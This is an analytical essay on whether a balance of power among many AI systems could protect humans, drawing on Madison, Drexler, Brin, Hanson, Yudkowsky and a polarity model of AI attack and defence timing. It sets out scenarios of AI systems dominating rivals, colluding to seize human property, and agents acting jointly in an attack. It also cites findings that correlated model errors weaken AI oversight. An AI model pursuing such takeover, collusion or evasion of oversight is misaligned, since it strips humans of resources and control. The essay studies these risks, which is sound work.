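# Balance of power among many AI systems as a safeguard for humans

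## What does it mean for AI systems to balance each other, and whom would that protect?

In a balance of power among AI systems, no system can dominate because others are able and willing to stop it. Some computer scientists, economists and novelists have proposed such a balance as a safeguard for humans. They worry that people will one day build AI systems more capable than themselves and will fail to give every one of those systems goals that humans can live with. If nobody can be sure that any single system is safe, they argue, it is better to have many that guard against one another. Part of the appeal is that nobody has to work out how to make a machine good. However, the balance might protect the AI systems from one another without protecting humans.

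### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions itself. For example, an agent told to get someone to Lisbon by Friday might compare fares, buy a ticket, notice a cancellation and rebook. A chatbot that only answers a question about air fares is not an agent. *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025), a law-journal article on personal AI assistants, adds the condition that an agent decides and acts on behalf of someone else. People who hire human agents count on this, and the argument over balance is about what happens if AI agents don't act on behalf of the people they are supposed to serve.

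A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals conflict with what its makers or users want. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce the number of open complaints, and the agent closes complaints without reading them. The company wanted satisfied customers, but the agent pursues a low count. The company can fix this fault. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the essayist Scott Alexander observed that Google patches Google Maps when it sends drivers off a cliff, whereas AI systems more powerful than their makers need not accept a patch and may act to prevent it.

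In a unipolar world, one actor holds decisive power, as an AI system would if it were so far ahead that no government or rival system could stop it. In a multipolar world, several actors hold comparable power, as Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia did in Europe after 1815. A balance of power also requires those actors to be willing to oppose any one of them that tries to take control, as the coalitions that fought Napoleon did. If the others did nothing while one power conquered its neighbors, the world would be multipolar without a balance, and it would not stay multipolar for long.

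Counting AI systems is harder than counting states because a model family, meaning the copies and close variants of one trained model, may run as thousands of agents at once. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimated that whoever trains the first AI system with human-level skills could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, a number he put at 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. These copies would look like a multipolar world but may behave more like one actor.

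### Madison and the balance among states

The older idea comes in two versions, and writers on AI borrow from both, often without saying which.

James Madison made the constitutional case for balancing power in Federalist No. 51, a 1788 newspaper essay in favour of ratifying the US Constitution. He did not expect officeholders to be virtuous, so he wanted each branch of government to have the means to resist the others, and the people in each branch to have a personal stake in defending it. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He also wrote that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. *Welcome New Players*, from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Eric Drexler co-founded, applies that line to AI. It treats large human organisations as an early kind of superintelligence and Madison as terrified of their misalignment. On this reading, he aimed to avoid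 tyranny, gave up on designing an ideal government, and accepted the friction that resulted.

But Madison called his checks, which set ambition against ambition, "auxiliary precautions". They backed up the primary control on the government, its dependence on the people, who could vote officeholders out.

In the theory of the balance of power among states, there is no common government or public to restrain the powers, so each state must look after its own survival. When one grows too strong, the others combine against it for fear of being next. Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its best-known modern form in 1979. Because this balance requires neither goodwill nor a constitution, it is a tempting model for a world of AI systems that nobody can command. But the theory predicts only that no single power will end up ruling all the others. It offers little protection to a small country next to a great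 power, and none to people inside the great powers who have no say in how those powers behave.

How well a balance among AI systems would protect humans depends largely on whether humans can still enforce the rules. If humans write the rules, oversee the systems that judge violations, and can shut down any AI that cheats, then AI systems that check each other resemble the branches of government in Madison's design. If the systems have outgrown human enforcement, they resemble states in an international balance of power, and humans resemble a small country among them.

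### How the idea reached AI

Foresight Institute quotes a line that it dates to 1988 from Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology: since institutions can control institutions, AI systems can control AI systems. In a footnote to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay in his newsletter AI Prospects, Drexler recalls that Marvin Minsky urged him around 1990 to publish his scheme for getting trustworthy answers to questions about AI safety. The scheme relied on checks and balances among AI systems that are diverse, individually untrustworthy and "robustly non-cooperating". Minsky was one of the founders of AI research, and *Life* magazine had quoted him in 1970 as warning that once computers got control, humans "would survive at their sufferance". Drexler published the scheme only decades later, in a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute,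 and he regrets the delay.

The story rests on Drexler's memory of one conversation, but it is still useful for showing how much the scheme requires. Drexler wanted engineers to choose which systems take part, what each one knows and which of them may communicate, so that dishonest cooperation fails. He did not claim that rival AI systems would balance each other by themselves. As in Madison's version, the balance has to be designed, here by engineers rather than the drafters of a constitution.

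David Brin, an astrophysicist and science-fiction writer, came to a similar view from the history of ideas. He argues that people can't see through their own delusions but their rivals easily can, and that the institutions of the Enlightenment work because they make rivals point out each other's errors. He calls this reciprocal accountability. Foresight Institute's post *Mind Children* quotes him as writing that the most reassuring sight for ordinary humans would be a great diversity of "mega minds" holding each other to account under civil rules. The post also includes an early objection from Michael Anissimov, who thought Brin was being anthropomorphic. Anissimov argued that humans care about being invited to join a society because of millions of years of social evolution, and that an AI system need not have any such motive. The institute replied that its argument doesn't rely on gratitude,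 because belonging to civilisation has such great advantages that a rational AI system would join anyway.

That reply answers Anissimov if the civilisation in question includes humans. But an AI system could get most of the same advantages, such as trade, specialisation and protection, from a society of other AI systems.

Brin's later article *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023) lists more specific conditions for AI systems to check each other. The most powerful systems need separate identities, since there can be no rivalry inside a single borderless system or among systems that one corporation controls. They need rewards, such as memory and processor time, for exposing the faults of rivals. Those that grow large while behaving well should be able to reproduce only by splitting into smaller entities, so that none becomes too big for the others to challenge. Brin called this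 last condition tricky and assumed that some systems would cheat. He agreed with a reader that competitive games need rules and referees.

Brin's scheme therefore depends on someone to hand out the memory and enforce the size limit. As long as humans do that, they hold Madison's key. Brin does not expect them to hold it for ever, writing that "there comes a point when you must trust your children". In *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, a collection of short pieces by Brin, Robin Hanson, Mike Godwin and others in *Reason* magazine, he proposes setting AI systems against each other on humans' behalf, as people already do with lawyers. This is his favourite comparison, and it has the same unstated dependence on enforcers, since lawyers have clients who can dismiss them and judges who can sanction them.

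OpenAI's founders made a different argument in December 2015, and it has probably done more than the others to spread the idea. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) reproduces an account in which they discussed over dinner whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many would be safer, because competing systems would check each other. Musk told Steven Levy of *Wired* that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Sam Altman, whom Foresight Institute quotes, said that many AIs would work to stop the few bad actors, just as the decent majority of people contains the occasional villain.

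OpenAI (2015) put the principle into its launch announcement, which calls for AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and to be spread as broadly and evenly as possible. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the day after the launch, quoted that sentence as ending "as is possible safely", which implies that wide access and safety can conflict. The word "safely" is missing from the text now on OpenAI's site and from the quotation in Alexander's reply, which he posted within the week.

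The founders were describing a balance among people who have AI, not among AI systems. The threat they had in mind was a human using AI as a tool. Alexander replied that talk of who will use a superhuman AI assumes that anybody can use it. He also imagined an atomic bomb that anyone could build from the parts of a Model T, and that would usually blow up the hemisphere if the builder made a mistake. Sending the plans to every household would end any monopoly on the bomb, but it would also end the world, because deterrence works on people who intend an attack and fear retaliation, not on careless builders. Alexander granted that the founders' case makes sense if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control, but a misaligned AI would not meet the second condition.

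### How writers put it now

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) is the recent work closest to Madison's argument, and it cites Federalist No. 51. Its three authors, all from a Google research team, think that training each AI system on human corrections cannot scale to billions of agents. They also think that societies of agents will need institutions with fixed roles, just as a courtroom has a judge and a jury whoever fills the seats. "Power must check power," they write. For example, a labour department's AI would audit a company's hiring algorithm for bias, and a court's AI would review the risk assessments of an AI in the executive branch. The proposal is untested, and it assumes that the auditing system will do its job even when this conflicts with the audited system's goals.

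The legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) would rather change what AI systems stand to gain. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, so that humans and AIs can make small, repeated trades that benefit both sides. In their proposal, peace comes from trade between humans and AIs rather than from rivalry among the AIs. Brin still favors rivalry, and in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* (2026) he called competition of this kind the only method that ever tamed human predators.

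The main objection, as Karnofsky states it, is that a balance of power among AIs does not seem to help if the AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them. What matters in that case is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. He assumes this coordination for the sake of argument and does not try to show that it would happen. He does show that we can't tell whether having many rival AIs protects humans without knowing whether they would oppose each other or unite against humans.

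The two most carefully defended hopes are Hanson's and Drexler's. Hanson, an economist, expects that AI systems with clashing aims will need law and property rights to keep the peace among themselves. Because seizing one group's property makes everyone else's less secure, he hopes they will leave human property alone too. Drexler expects that general AI capability can come from a collection of services, each limited to particular tasks, with agents as only one product among many. He calls this comprehensive AI services (CAIS). He hopes it will let humans benefit from very capable AI, and use diverse systems to check each other's work, without building a unified agent that might seek control.

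### Three tests

The idea that a balance among AI systems keeps humans safe combines three claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

1. The domination test: does the balance stop any one AI system from taking control of the rest?
2. The collusion test: does it stop several AI systems from acting jointly against the humans who expected them to check each other?
3. The share test: does it leave humans a secure share, meaning enough resources and legal standing to live as they choose, which nobody else can take away at will?

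Minsky's "sufferance" fails the share test even if the sufferance lasts a thousand years.

Not everyone thinks the share test should count. In the *Reason* collection, Hanson argues that people should see future AIs as descendants, not rivals, and indulge them as parents indulge children who adopt different values and win the arguments. Someone with that view could accept humans losing their share. But whether a balance protects humans is a separate question from whether that loss would be bad.

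The tests can give very different results. In a hypothetical world with 100 units of land, factories and computing power, three AI systems control 30 units each and humans hold the remaining 10. If one AI system attacks another, the third has good reason to help the victim, because otherwise it may be left alone against a conqueror with 60 units. An attacker would therefore have 30 units against 60, so no system attacks, and this world passes the domination test.

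Now the three AI systems agree to take the humans' 10 units and divide them evenly, which leaves each with 33⅓. A lone attacker would still face rivals with twice its strength, so the balance among the systems is as sound as before, and it gave none of them a reason to refuse. This world now fails the collusion test and the share test, though no system is any closer to domination.

The share test can also fail by itself. Suppose the three AI systems never collude, but bid up the price of energy and land until humans lawfully sell their 10 units, piece by piece, to pay their bills.

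The humans look stronger if there are only two AI systems, with 45 units each. The humans' 10 units then decide any contest between the systems, so each system has a reason to court the humans, though the two could instead split the humans' units equally and remain evenly matched. With three systems at 30 units each, any two that ally have 60 against the third's 30, and the humans' 10 cannot change the result. In this toy model, a third AI system makes domination harder but leaves the humans with less to offer.

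## Would a balance among AI systems form, and would it last?

A balance needs at least two systems that can stop each other. Whether two such systems will exist at the same time depends mostly on how far the leading system advances before the next one is developed.

### The 2008 debate on sudden takeoff

In late 2008 Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world economy. The posts became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI system improving its own abilities very fast. Hanson later described the disputed scenario in his book *Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In this scenario, one AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global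 scale, find a big innovation in the system's architecture, and quickly pull ahead.

Hanson thought this unlikely because innovation rarely works that way. His main example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Despite this head start, about as good as anyone has had, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

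Hanson also compared the great transitions of the past. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. He estimated that farming spread roughly half by farmers taking over territory and half by locals copying them. The pioneers of the Industrial Revolution gained a modest advantage without taking over the world. He attributed the smaller gains of later leaders mainly to information leaking more easily, as rivals copy the leader and the leader needs inputs that its rivals make. He considered a single winner more likely if quality depends on a few crucial design choices or if each win makes the next one easier, and less likely with shared standards, leaks and trade.

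Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never improved Engelbart's brain. Throughout history, people have made better and better things, but this progress never sped up the brains that produced it. An AI system that could rewrite its own code would not have this limit. Any gain in its intelligence would help it find the next gain, and he expected a cascade. He answered the objection that each step might get exponentially harder by arguing that natural selection got from apes to humans under roughly constant pressure without running into that problem.

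That alone would not produce a single winner, because everyone might improve together. So Yudkowsky also argued that the gains would stay in one place. AI systems would store what they know in different forms, so a system could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to a system with a different design. He noted that AI programmers in 2008 might use someone else's raw data but never bought ready-made knowledge to plug into their programs.

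Hanson thought the case for the cascade was weak. He wrote that dozens of factors usually reinforce each other in an economy, but diminishing returns cancel most of the feedback, so growth is usually steady and exponential. He read Yudkowsky as predicting growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude within about a week. Yudkowsky did not accept the one-week figure and thought it might take some years to get an AI system to the critical point. He said that a two-year takeoff would support his argument just as well. Hanson pointed out that if the system was visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that projects have kept secrets for two years before.

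Later events supported Hanson on some points and Yudkowsky on others. The claim that AI systems can't trade what they have learned has held up poorly, because developers now publish trained models that anyone can download and build on. These models are close to the ready-made knowledge that Yudkowsky said nobody bought. But Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone would build a system with human-like skill at biology research and nothing else, and today's strongest systems are general. He understood Hanson's alternative to be a large population of specialised AIs that could match a person only together.

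Hanson has kept his view. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he wrote that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each rare. If the three are independent, they are very unlikely to happen together. But a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that they aren't independent, since a system that can improve itself would probably produce the lumpy advance too. This seems right, and it weakens Hanson's argument a good deal. Hanson did say at a 2011 debate that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody should be working on the problem.

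Even if Hanson is right and no single AI comes to dominate, humans might still not get a share of the gains. Yudkowsky argued that if many diverse AIs improved together by trading with each other, biological humans could not install the improvements. He compared humans to a country in which no one can invest.

### Economies of scale from copying

A leader doesn't need a sudden takeoff to swallow its rivals if size itself pays well enough. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that AI removes the main thing that now keeps companies from growing without limit. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI system that can do roughly any mental work a person can.)

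Large companies spread fixed costs over more sales, and their networks are worth more to each user. When two monopolies merge, each can also supply the other at cost instead of adding a markup. But large companies also bear the cost of getting people with different interests to work together. Managers have to monitor staff, staff hide bad news, and departments fight over budgets. These costs rise faster than headcount, since ten people form 45 pairs who might be at odds, while a hundred people form 4,950. At some size the costs cancel out the advantages, and the company stops growing.

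If all the workers were copies of one AI system, each trying to do what the chief executive wants, no pair of them would have anything to fight over, and they wouldn't need to audit one another. Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run the entire economy if output is all that matters. He expected some governments to notice this, nationalise their industries and put them under a single AI, and he thought these countries would outcompete those that refused.

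Dai's argument explains why each power would become more unified internally, but it does not by itself explain why only one would remain. If five countries have AI systems of similar quality, all five can reorganise in the same way and become very large, very efficient rivals. For one power to dominate, something else is needed, such as a big gap in capability or a government that moves while the others hesitate. Copies that share a goal also still have to pass information to each other, and a single planner's mistakes are repeated everywhere. But the argument does cast doubt on a balance inside a country, where antitrust law would have to block mergers that really do make everyone's goods cheaper.

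### Attack, defence and lag

Whether the leader can knock out its rivals before they can protect themselves depends partly on timing. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model of this in a paper on what they call the polarity problem.

The model starts with two AI systems that both want power. Each goes through a takeoff, the period between coming into existence and being loose and capable enough to plan an attack or a defence. The leader starts first, and the follower starts later by some lag. An attack permanently disables a rival that has no defence in place, while a finished defence works for good. Takeoff takes the same time for both systems, so it cancels out, and three quantities remain. One power wins if

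attack time < lag + defence time.

The outcome is multipolar if attack time is longer than lag and defence time together.

Suppose that takeoff takes 100 days, the follower is 20 days behind the leader, an attack takes 45 days to prepare and a defence takes 15. The leader can start planning on day 100 and strike on day 145. The follower can start planning on day 120 and has its defence ready on day 135, ten days before the leader can strike, so both survive. If the follower were 40 days behind, its defence would not be ready until day 155, and it would already have been destroyed.

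The follower starts later than the leader, so it has to defend faster than the leader attacks. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ran their model with an average lag of 60 days, six days for the attack and three for the defence, with a little random variation, a single winner was almost certain. With a lag of 15 days, 30 for the attack and three for the defence, the chance of a single winner was about 0.3 percent. The result therefore depends on the inputs, which nobody knows. The two philosophers argued provisionally that lag and defence time will each probably exceed attack time, and either would be enough to produce a single winner. They drew on research into computer security, where attackers tend to have the advantage when both sides spend little, because an attacker needs to find only one hole that the defender has missed. The advantage may pass to the defender when both sides spend a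 lot, because a defender who finds nearly all the holes leaves little to attack.

A system that could win might still decide not to try. In a fuller version of the model, the leader compares what it expects from attacking with what it expects from leaving the others alone. If it values victory at 100, peace at 50 and a failed attack at 40, it gains by attacking whenever its chance of success is above 17 percent. If failure would instead ruin it, at a value of minus 400, its chance must be above 90 percent. This is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put so much weight on making a failed attack worse for the attacker, for example through retaliation or the loss of trade.

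Having more rivals also helps maintain a balance, as does doubt about who is ahead. A system that isn't sure it is the leader risks being attacked while it prepares its own attack, so it does better to spend its time on defence. An attacker also has to beat every rival, so if it has a 90 percent chance against each and those chances are independent, it has a 59 percent chance of beating five rivals and a 35 percent chance of beating ten.

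The model leaves out repeated encounters, humans and, deliberately, bargaining. A follower could offer the leader concessions to be left alone, but the leader could attack at least as easily after taking them, so the follower has little reason to make the offer. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side can't be trusted to keep it once power shifts. If AI systems turn out to be good at making binding promises, or even at merging their goals by agreement, the model's calculations in days matter much less.

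### Would fear keep each system modest?

The venture capitalist Albert Wenger is more hopeful that fear would restrain AI systems. His blog post *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (Continuations, 2025) responds to a proposal that the United States build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, in a single state project modelled on the atomic bomb. Wenger argues that the bomb became safe to live with only after its secrets leaked to the Soviet Union, because two nuclear powers could destroy each other, while a single one could have done as it liked. He expects a similar balance among AI systems. One that took too much would draw attacks from the rest, even if none of them cared about humans, so each would avoid attention and gather only what it needed for its own projects. The title comes from the *Three-Body Problem* novels, in which civilisations stay silent so that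 stronger ones won't find and destroy them.

The analogies of nuclear deterrence and a dark forest are hard to reconcile. Deterrence works because each side can see that the other has missiles and that some of them would survive a first strike, whereas a dark forest works because nobody can see anybody else. An AI system that hides its size from its rivals also hides whatever it is preparing, and the rivals can't punish growth they can't detect. In the polarity model, secrecy does make an attack less attractive by creating doubt about who is ahead, but it creates just as much doubt about who is growing too fast.

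Retaliation is another difficulty. If an attack disables its victim for good, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume, the victim can't hit back and only a third system can punish the attacker. That system must notice the attack, be strong enough to respond, and prefer fighting now to facing a more dangerous attacker later. Great powers have often failed to do this.

At least for now, an AI system also does not fully control its own size. Companies build data centres openly because their customers and investors want them to. Even a cautious system will look threatening if its owner keeps doubling its computing power. Wenger's argument applies best to systems that already control their own resources, the situation in which humans have the least say. He admitted that many such systems might join forces against humanity. Even if his equilibrium held, a system could still take what humans own in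 amounts too small to alarm the others.

### The gap between developers in 2026

So far the leading developers are close together and the lead changes. On 7 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place with 53 points on an index of test results from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, 2026). By the end of the month, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Developers who publish their trained models for anyone to download were some way behind. In September, SiliconANGLE reported Xiaomi's claim that its best model scored 46.3, ahead of other open models.

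This looks more like the world Hanson describes than the "brain in a box" scenario. But index scores are a poor guide to the lag in the polarity model, because there is no agreed way to convert a five-point gap into days, and a developer may have a stronger model internally than the one it sells.

The bigger doubt is what happens when AI systems do the research that produces the next AI system. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, says the major American labs have begun automating large parts of their research and engineering. It forecasts that within a year or two each lab's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it software. Anthropic reported a similar trend in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI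 research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate deserves some suspicion because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

If AI progress speeds up, the same time lag between two labs can produce a much larger gap in power. Consider two labs that improve at the same rate, with one three months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19 percent ahead. If research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same three-month lag makes the leader eight times as capable.

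The polarity model gives a similar result. In the example where both systems survived, the lag was 20 days, the attack took 45 and the defence took 15. If faster AI cuts the attack and defence times to a third, the attack takes 15 days and the defence five, but the lag stays at 20 because it reflects when the two projects started. The lag and defence together now take 25 days, longer than the attack, so the follower loses. Speeding up both sides equally therefore favours whoever started first. For the balance to last, the lag has to shrink about as fast as everything else. That could happen if followers use the leader's published ideas or products to catch up, but not if the leader stops publishing and keeps its best systems for its own research.

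Automated research may run into limits that keep the leading AI systems within reach of each other for longer. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating research and development is not sufficient for superintelligence. The title alludes to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. An AI researcher that keeps getting better at raising test scores may not get better at everything else. Reed himself says his essay makes "bombastic claims", but the worry is sensible.

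### How many powers are there?

Even if several developers keep pace with each other, ten thousand agents from one model family may still act as one, like the copies Karnofsky imagined, because they share their training, whatever goals it actually gave them, and usually an owner. If one of them has reason to seize something, the others probably do too. *AGIs as collectives* similarly says that it can be useful to think of many cooperating agents as a single AGI, and adds that the danger to chimpanzees came from millions of humans learning from each other rather than from one clever human.

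Copies of the same model can still work against each other. If two companies in a lawsuit used the same model, each copy would argue for its client. It is unclear whether they would keep opposing each other over something that all the copies wanted. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents joined in a single attack on the AI company Hugging Face, so agents from one developer can at least act together without being told to. It makes sense to count a model family as one power in a balance until there is evidence that its copies would stop each other.

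If three AI systems have 30 units of power each and two turn out to be copies of one model, those two form a bloc of 60 against 30 and the balance is gone. Copying also weakens an argument that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make for having many systems. Suppose each new AI system has a ten percent chance of sharing human values. A single AI ruler would then have a ten percent chance of being friendly to humans. In a large population, about ten percent of the systems would be friendly and would advocate for humans. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one is friendly is 65 percent. With ten copies of one system, it is ten percent, the same as with a single ruler, because either all the copies are friendly or none are.

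Models from different companies may be less independent than they seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and on a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

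In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. They found that this overlap grows as models become more capable. When models graded other models' answers, the graders favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own.

Models that give the same wrong answers on a test don't necessarily share goals. Some of the agreement may come from questions with a tempting wrong option, which fools people as well, and neither study tested whether models from rival developers would side with each other against humans. But the results do undermine the assumption that the models fail independently. An attacker that finds a flaw in one defender may have found it in most of them, and then its 90 percent chance against one rival could stay close to 90 percent against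 ten.

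## Why might AI systems respect human property and law?

In the toy world, three AI systems with 30 units each agreed to divide the humans' 10 units, and the balance among the systems gave none of them a reason to refuse. Hanson thinks the law would give them a reason, because robbing humans would weaken the property rules that the AI systems themselves rely on.

### Choosing a country

Hanson made the argument in *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had asked his law and economics students what sort of robots, meaning AI systems of any kind, they would want in the future. Most wanted robots that were stupid, short-lived, easy to kill and without values of their own. They said that if he chose to become a robot himself, he should lose all his human privileges. Two dozen experts at a workshop around the same time were more willing to accept robots with great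 abilities, but most agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the big picture.

Hanson asked his readers to imagine having to leave their country and pick another. They would want a place that pays well for their skills, sells good things cheaply, and keeps theft and violence in check. Hardly anyone would look for a nation of short, sickly and stupid people, or compare countries by how their citizens answer surveys about values. Hanson thought people should judge immigrants in the same way, and want newcomers who are capable and obey the law. He allowed some exceptions. A hiker might dislike newcomers who crowd the trails, and might like those who share her taste in food, because more shops will then stock it. Immigrants with votes could overturn the law, and very unhappy ones could revolt. But he expected peace and productivity to matter more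 in most cases.

Then he changed the question to where someone would retire. A retiree cares much less whether the locals value her skills, but she still cares about prices and whether anyone will steal her savings.

The two choices correspond to two periods in Hanson's account of the future. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, humans will work and trade with them, and should want them to be as capable as possible and to settle disputes by law. A robot that can get things only through trade is a good neighbour whatever its goals. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will have few skills to sell and will live on what they own, like retirees abroad. Hanson expected the world to be so rich by then that this "retirement income" would buy a comfortable life, though that depends on how much human property would be worth.

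His argument depends on the robots using the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they use with humans. A retiree abroad is fairly safe if the courts that protect her house also protect the locals' houses, because the locals then have their own reasons to keep the courts honest. If the country had separate courts for foreigners, the locals could be satisfied with their own courts while hers failed to protect her.

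In Hanson's later writing, AI systems have their own reason to keep the law, so he doesn't rely on engineers to make them obedient. If he did, it would be fair to object, as one reader did, that engineers who can build robots to value obedience to the law could presumably give them other good values too.

### Why a theft from humans would cost AI systems

In April 2010, Hanson commented on a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers about AI systems that outgrow humans. He recommended playing down the distinction between "them" and "us", and using the same institutions to keep the peace within and between the groups. Later, in *Chalmers Reply #2*, he more specifically proposed strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, so that older generations could save for their later years and pay younger ones to stay loyal to old values. He argued that if courts enforced such contracts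 simply and for everybody, later generations would hesitate to break them, for fear that the rest of contract law would unravel too.

Chalmers favoured AI systems that had provably benign values and would provably pass them on to any system they built. Hanson thought this would take very strict controls, whereas people have enforced contracts between generations many times. He agreed with Chalmers that contracts would not work in every scenario.

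The mechanism works through expectations. Suppose that an AI system owns a data centre and does not have to guard it heavily, because it expects the others to punish any thief. It expects this because other owners have been safe in the past. Then a group of AI systems seizes everything that humans own, and nobody punishes them. Every AI system now knows that a lawful title did not protect an owner who was too weak to fight. Since any of them might be the weak one some day, they all spend more on guards and less on building things, and they lend less, because a borrower's property might disappear. Even the thieves suffer, since there is less to buy with what they took. An AI system that reasons in this way leaves humans alone if

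its share of what humans own < what it loses because every owner is now less secure.

In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited in January 2026), the essayist Guive Assadi estimates Alaska's wealth, excluding federal land and buildings, at roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for every other American. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it all, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they don't partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody would feel their own property was safe afterwards. He also cites the Bolsheviks, who nationalised industry without compensation between 1918 and 1921 and requisitioned the peasants' crops. The economy collapsed, and Lenin retreated within a few years. The civil war was also doing a lot of damage, so it is unclear how much of the collapse the seizures caused.

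*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by Salib and Goldstein, the other main proponents of legal rights for AI, gives a better illustration in a footnote. It quotes the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal, where the Inquisition confiscated the assets of merchants it suspected of being secret Jews. Anyone who had lent money to an imprisoned merchant could not get it back, so foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portuguese merchants at all, including those the Inquisition did not suspect.

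This mechanism would not require AI systems to have human instincts. Assadi points out that people did not evolve to respect private wealth. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm described hunter-gatherer bands that used ridicule, ostracism and sometimes murder to force skilled hunters to share their catch. Assadi regards secure property as a focal point, meaning a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to. This requires neither affection nor equal strength. He concludes that AI systems would have a reason to spare humans even after human work lost all its value.

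### Could AI systems have one law for themselves and another for humans?

The Alaska example offers limited reassurance, because it relies on people in Ohio being able to imagine that Ohio might be next. A society can keep property safe among its own members while robbing people it regards as outsiders. In the 1830s the US government took the Cherokees' land, despite its treaties with them, and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi replies that President Jackson acted out of racism and because he lacked the police to keep settlers off the land. He adds that the decision hurt the United States, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the Indian Wars became worse. But that reaction came from the other tribes. For the mechanism to have protected the Cherokees, white Americans would have had to trust each other's land titles less, and Assadi gives no evidence that they did.

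Assadi's better reply is that AI systems need not divide the world into AIs and humans. They could just as easily form coalitions that include humans, or split by developer or purpose. A man selling ice cream on the beach is far less able to organise than Amazon, yet Amazon does not seize his cart, because both belong to the same legal system. Assadi thinks the clearest case in which taking everything benefited the stronger side was the British colonisation of Tasmania, where a powerful society suddenly met an isolated one with no authorities to negotiate with. He therefore expects humans to be safer if many kinds of AI system develop gradually and join organisations alongside people.

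This makes the argument depend on how the AI systems see the world. AIs and humans are easy to tell apart, and the law already treats them differently, since humans can own AI systems but AI systems can't own anything.

Assadi also considers whether AI systems that are much better than humans at cooperating might keep property rights for themselves alone. He doubts it, because even perfectly rational parties can hide their strengths from each other or break promises later. Two AI systems could jointly build a third to enforce a treaty, but one might secretly plant a flaw in it. If AI systems still have to judge each other by past behaviour, one that robs humans gives the others a reason to distrust it.

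### Could they change the law?

Whoever has power over the law can take from humans legally. A reader of Hanson's later post imagined 100 trillion AIs and 10 billion humans voting on whether to remove oxygen from the air, since it corrodes metal and feeds fires. Everyone alive who needs oxygen would get a subsidy for life, and newcomers would have to pay the market price. The reader added that hyperinflation could wipe out humans' savings, leaving them to live on what they could earn.

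These examples are difficult for Hanson's argument because they involve no theft. The oxygen rule would apply equally to humans and AI systems, but only humans need to breathe. An AI system would have no reason to think that its data centre would be taken next, so the fear that protects human property from theft would not protect humans from such a vote.

The worry about inflation is easier to answer, because inflation also hurts AI systems that hold money or have lent it, and humans can own land and shares instead of cash. Salib and Goldstein make a related point about taxes when discussing whether AI systems would need the vote to be secure. Foreign companies can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because those governments would lose the trade. The same reasoning would protect outvoted humans, but only as long as AI systems gained something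 from trading with them. Hanson proposes making contract enforcement so routine that nobody wants to meddle with it. But enforcing pension contracts would not guarantee that humans have breathable air.

### What if one AI system doesn't need the law?

Another reader, commenting on the 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, wrote that people fear robots because robots might seize central power, and don't much mind what else they want. The reader argued that fair markets have existed only where somebody stopped the elite from cheating, and that any law worth having must include effective ways to prevent centralised power.

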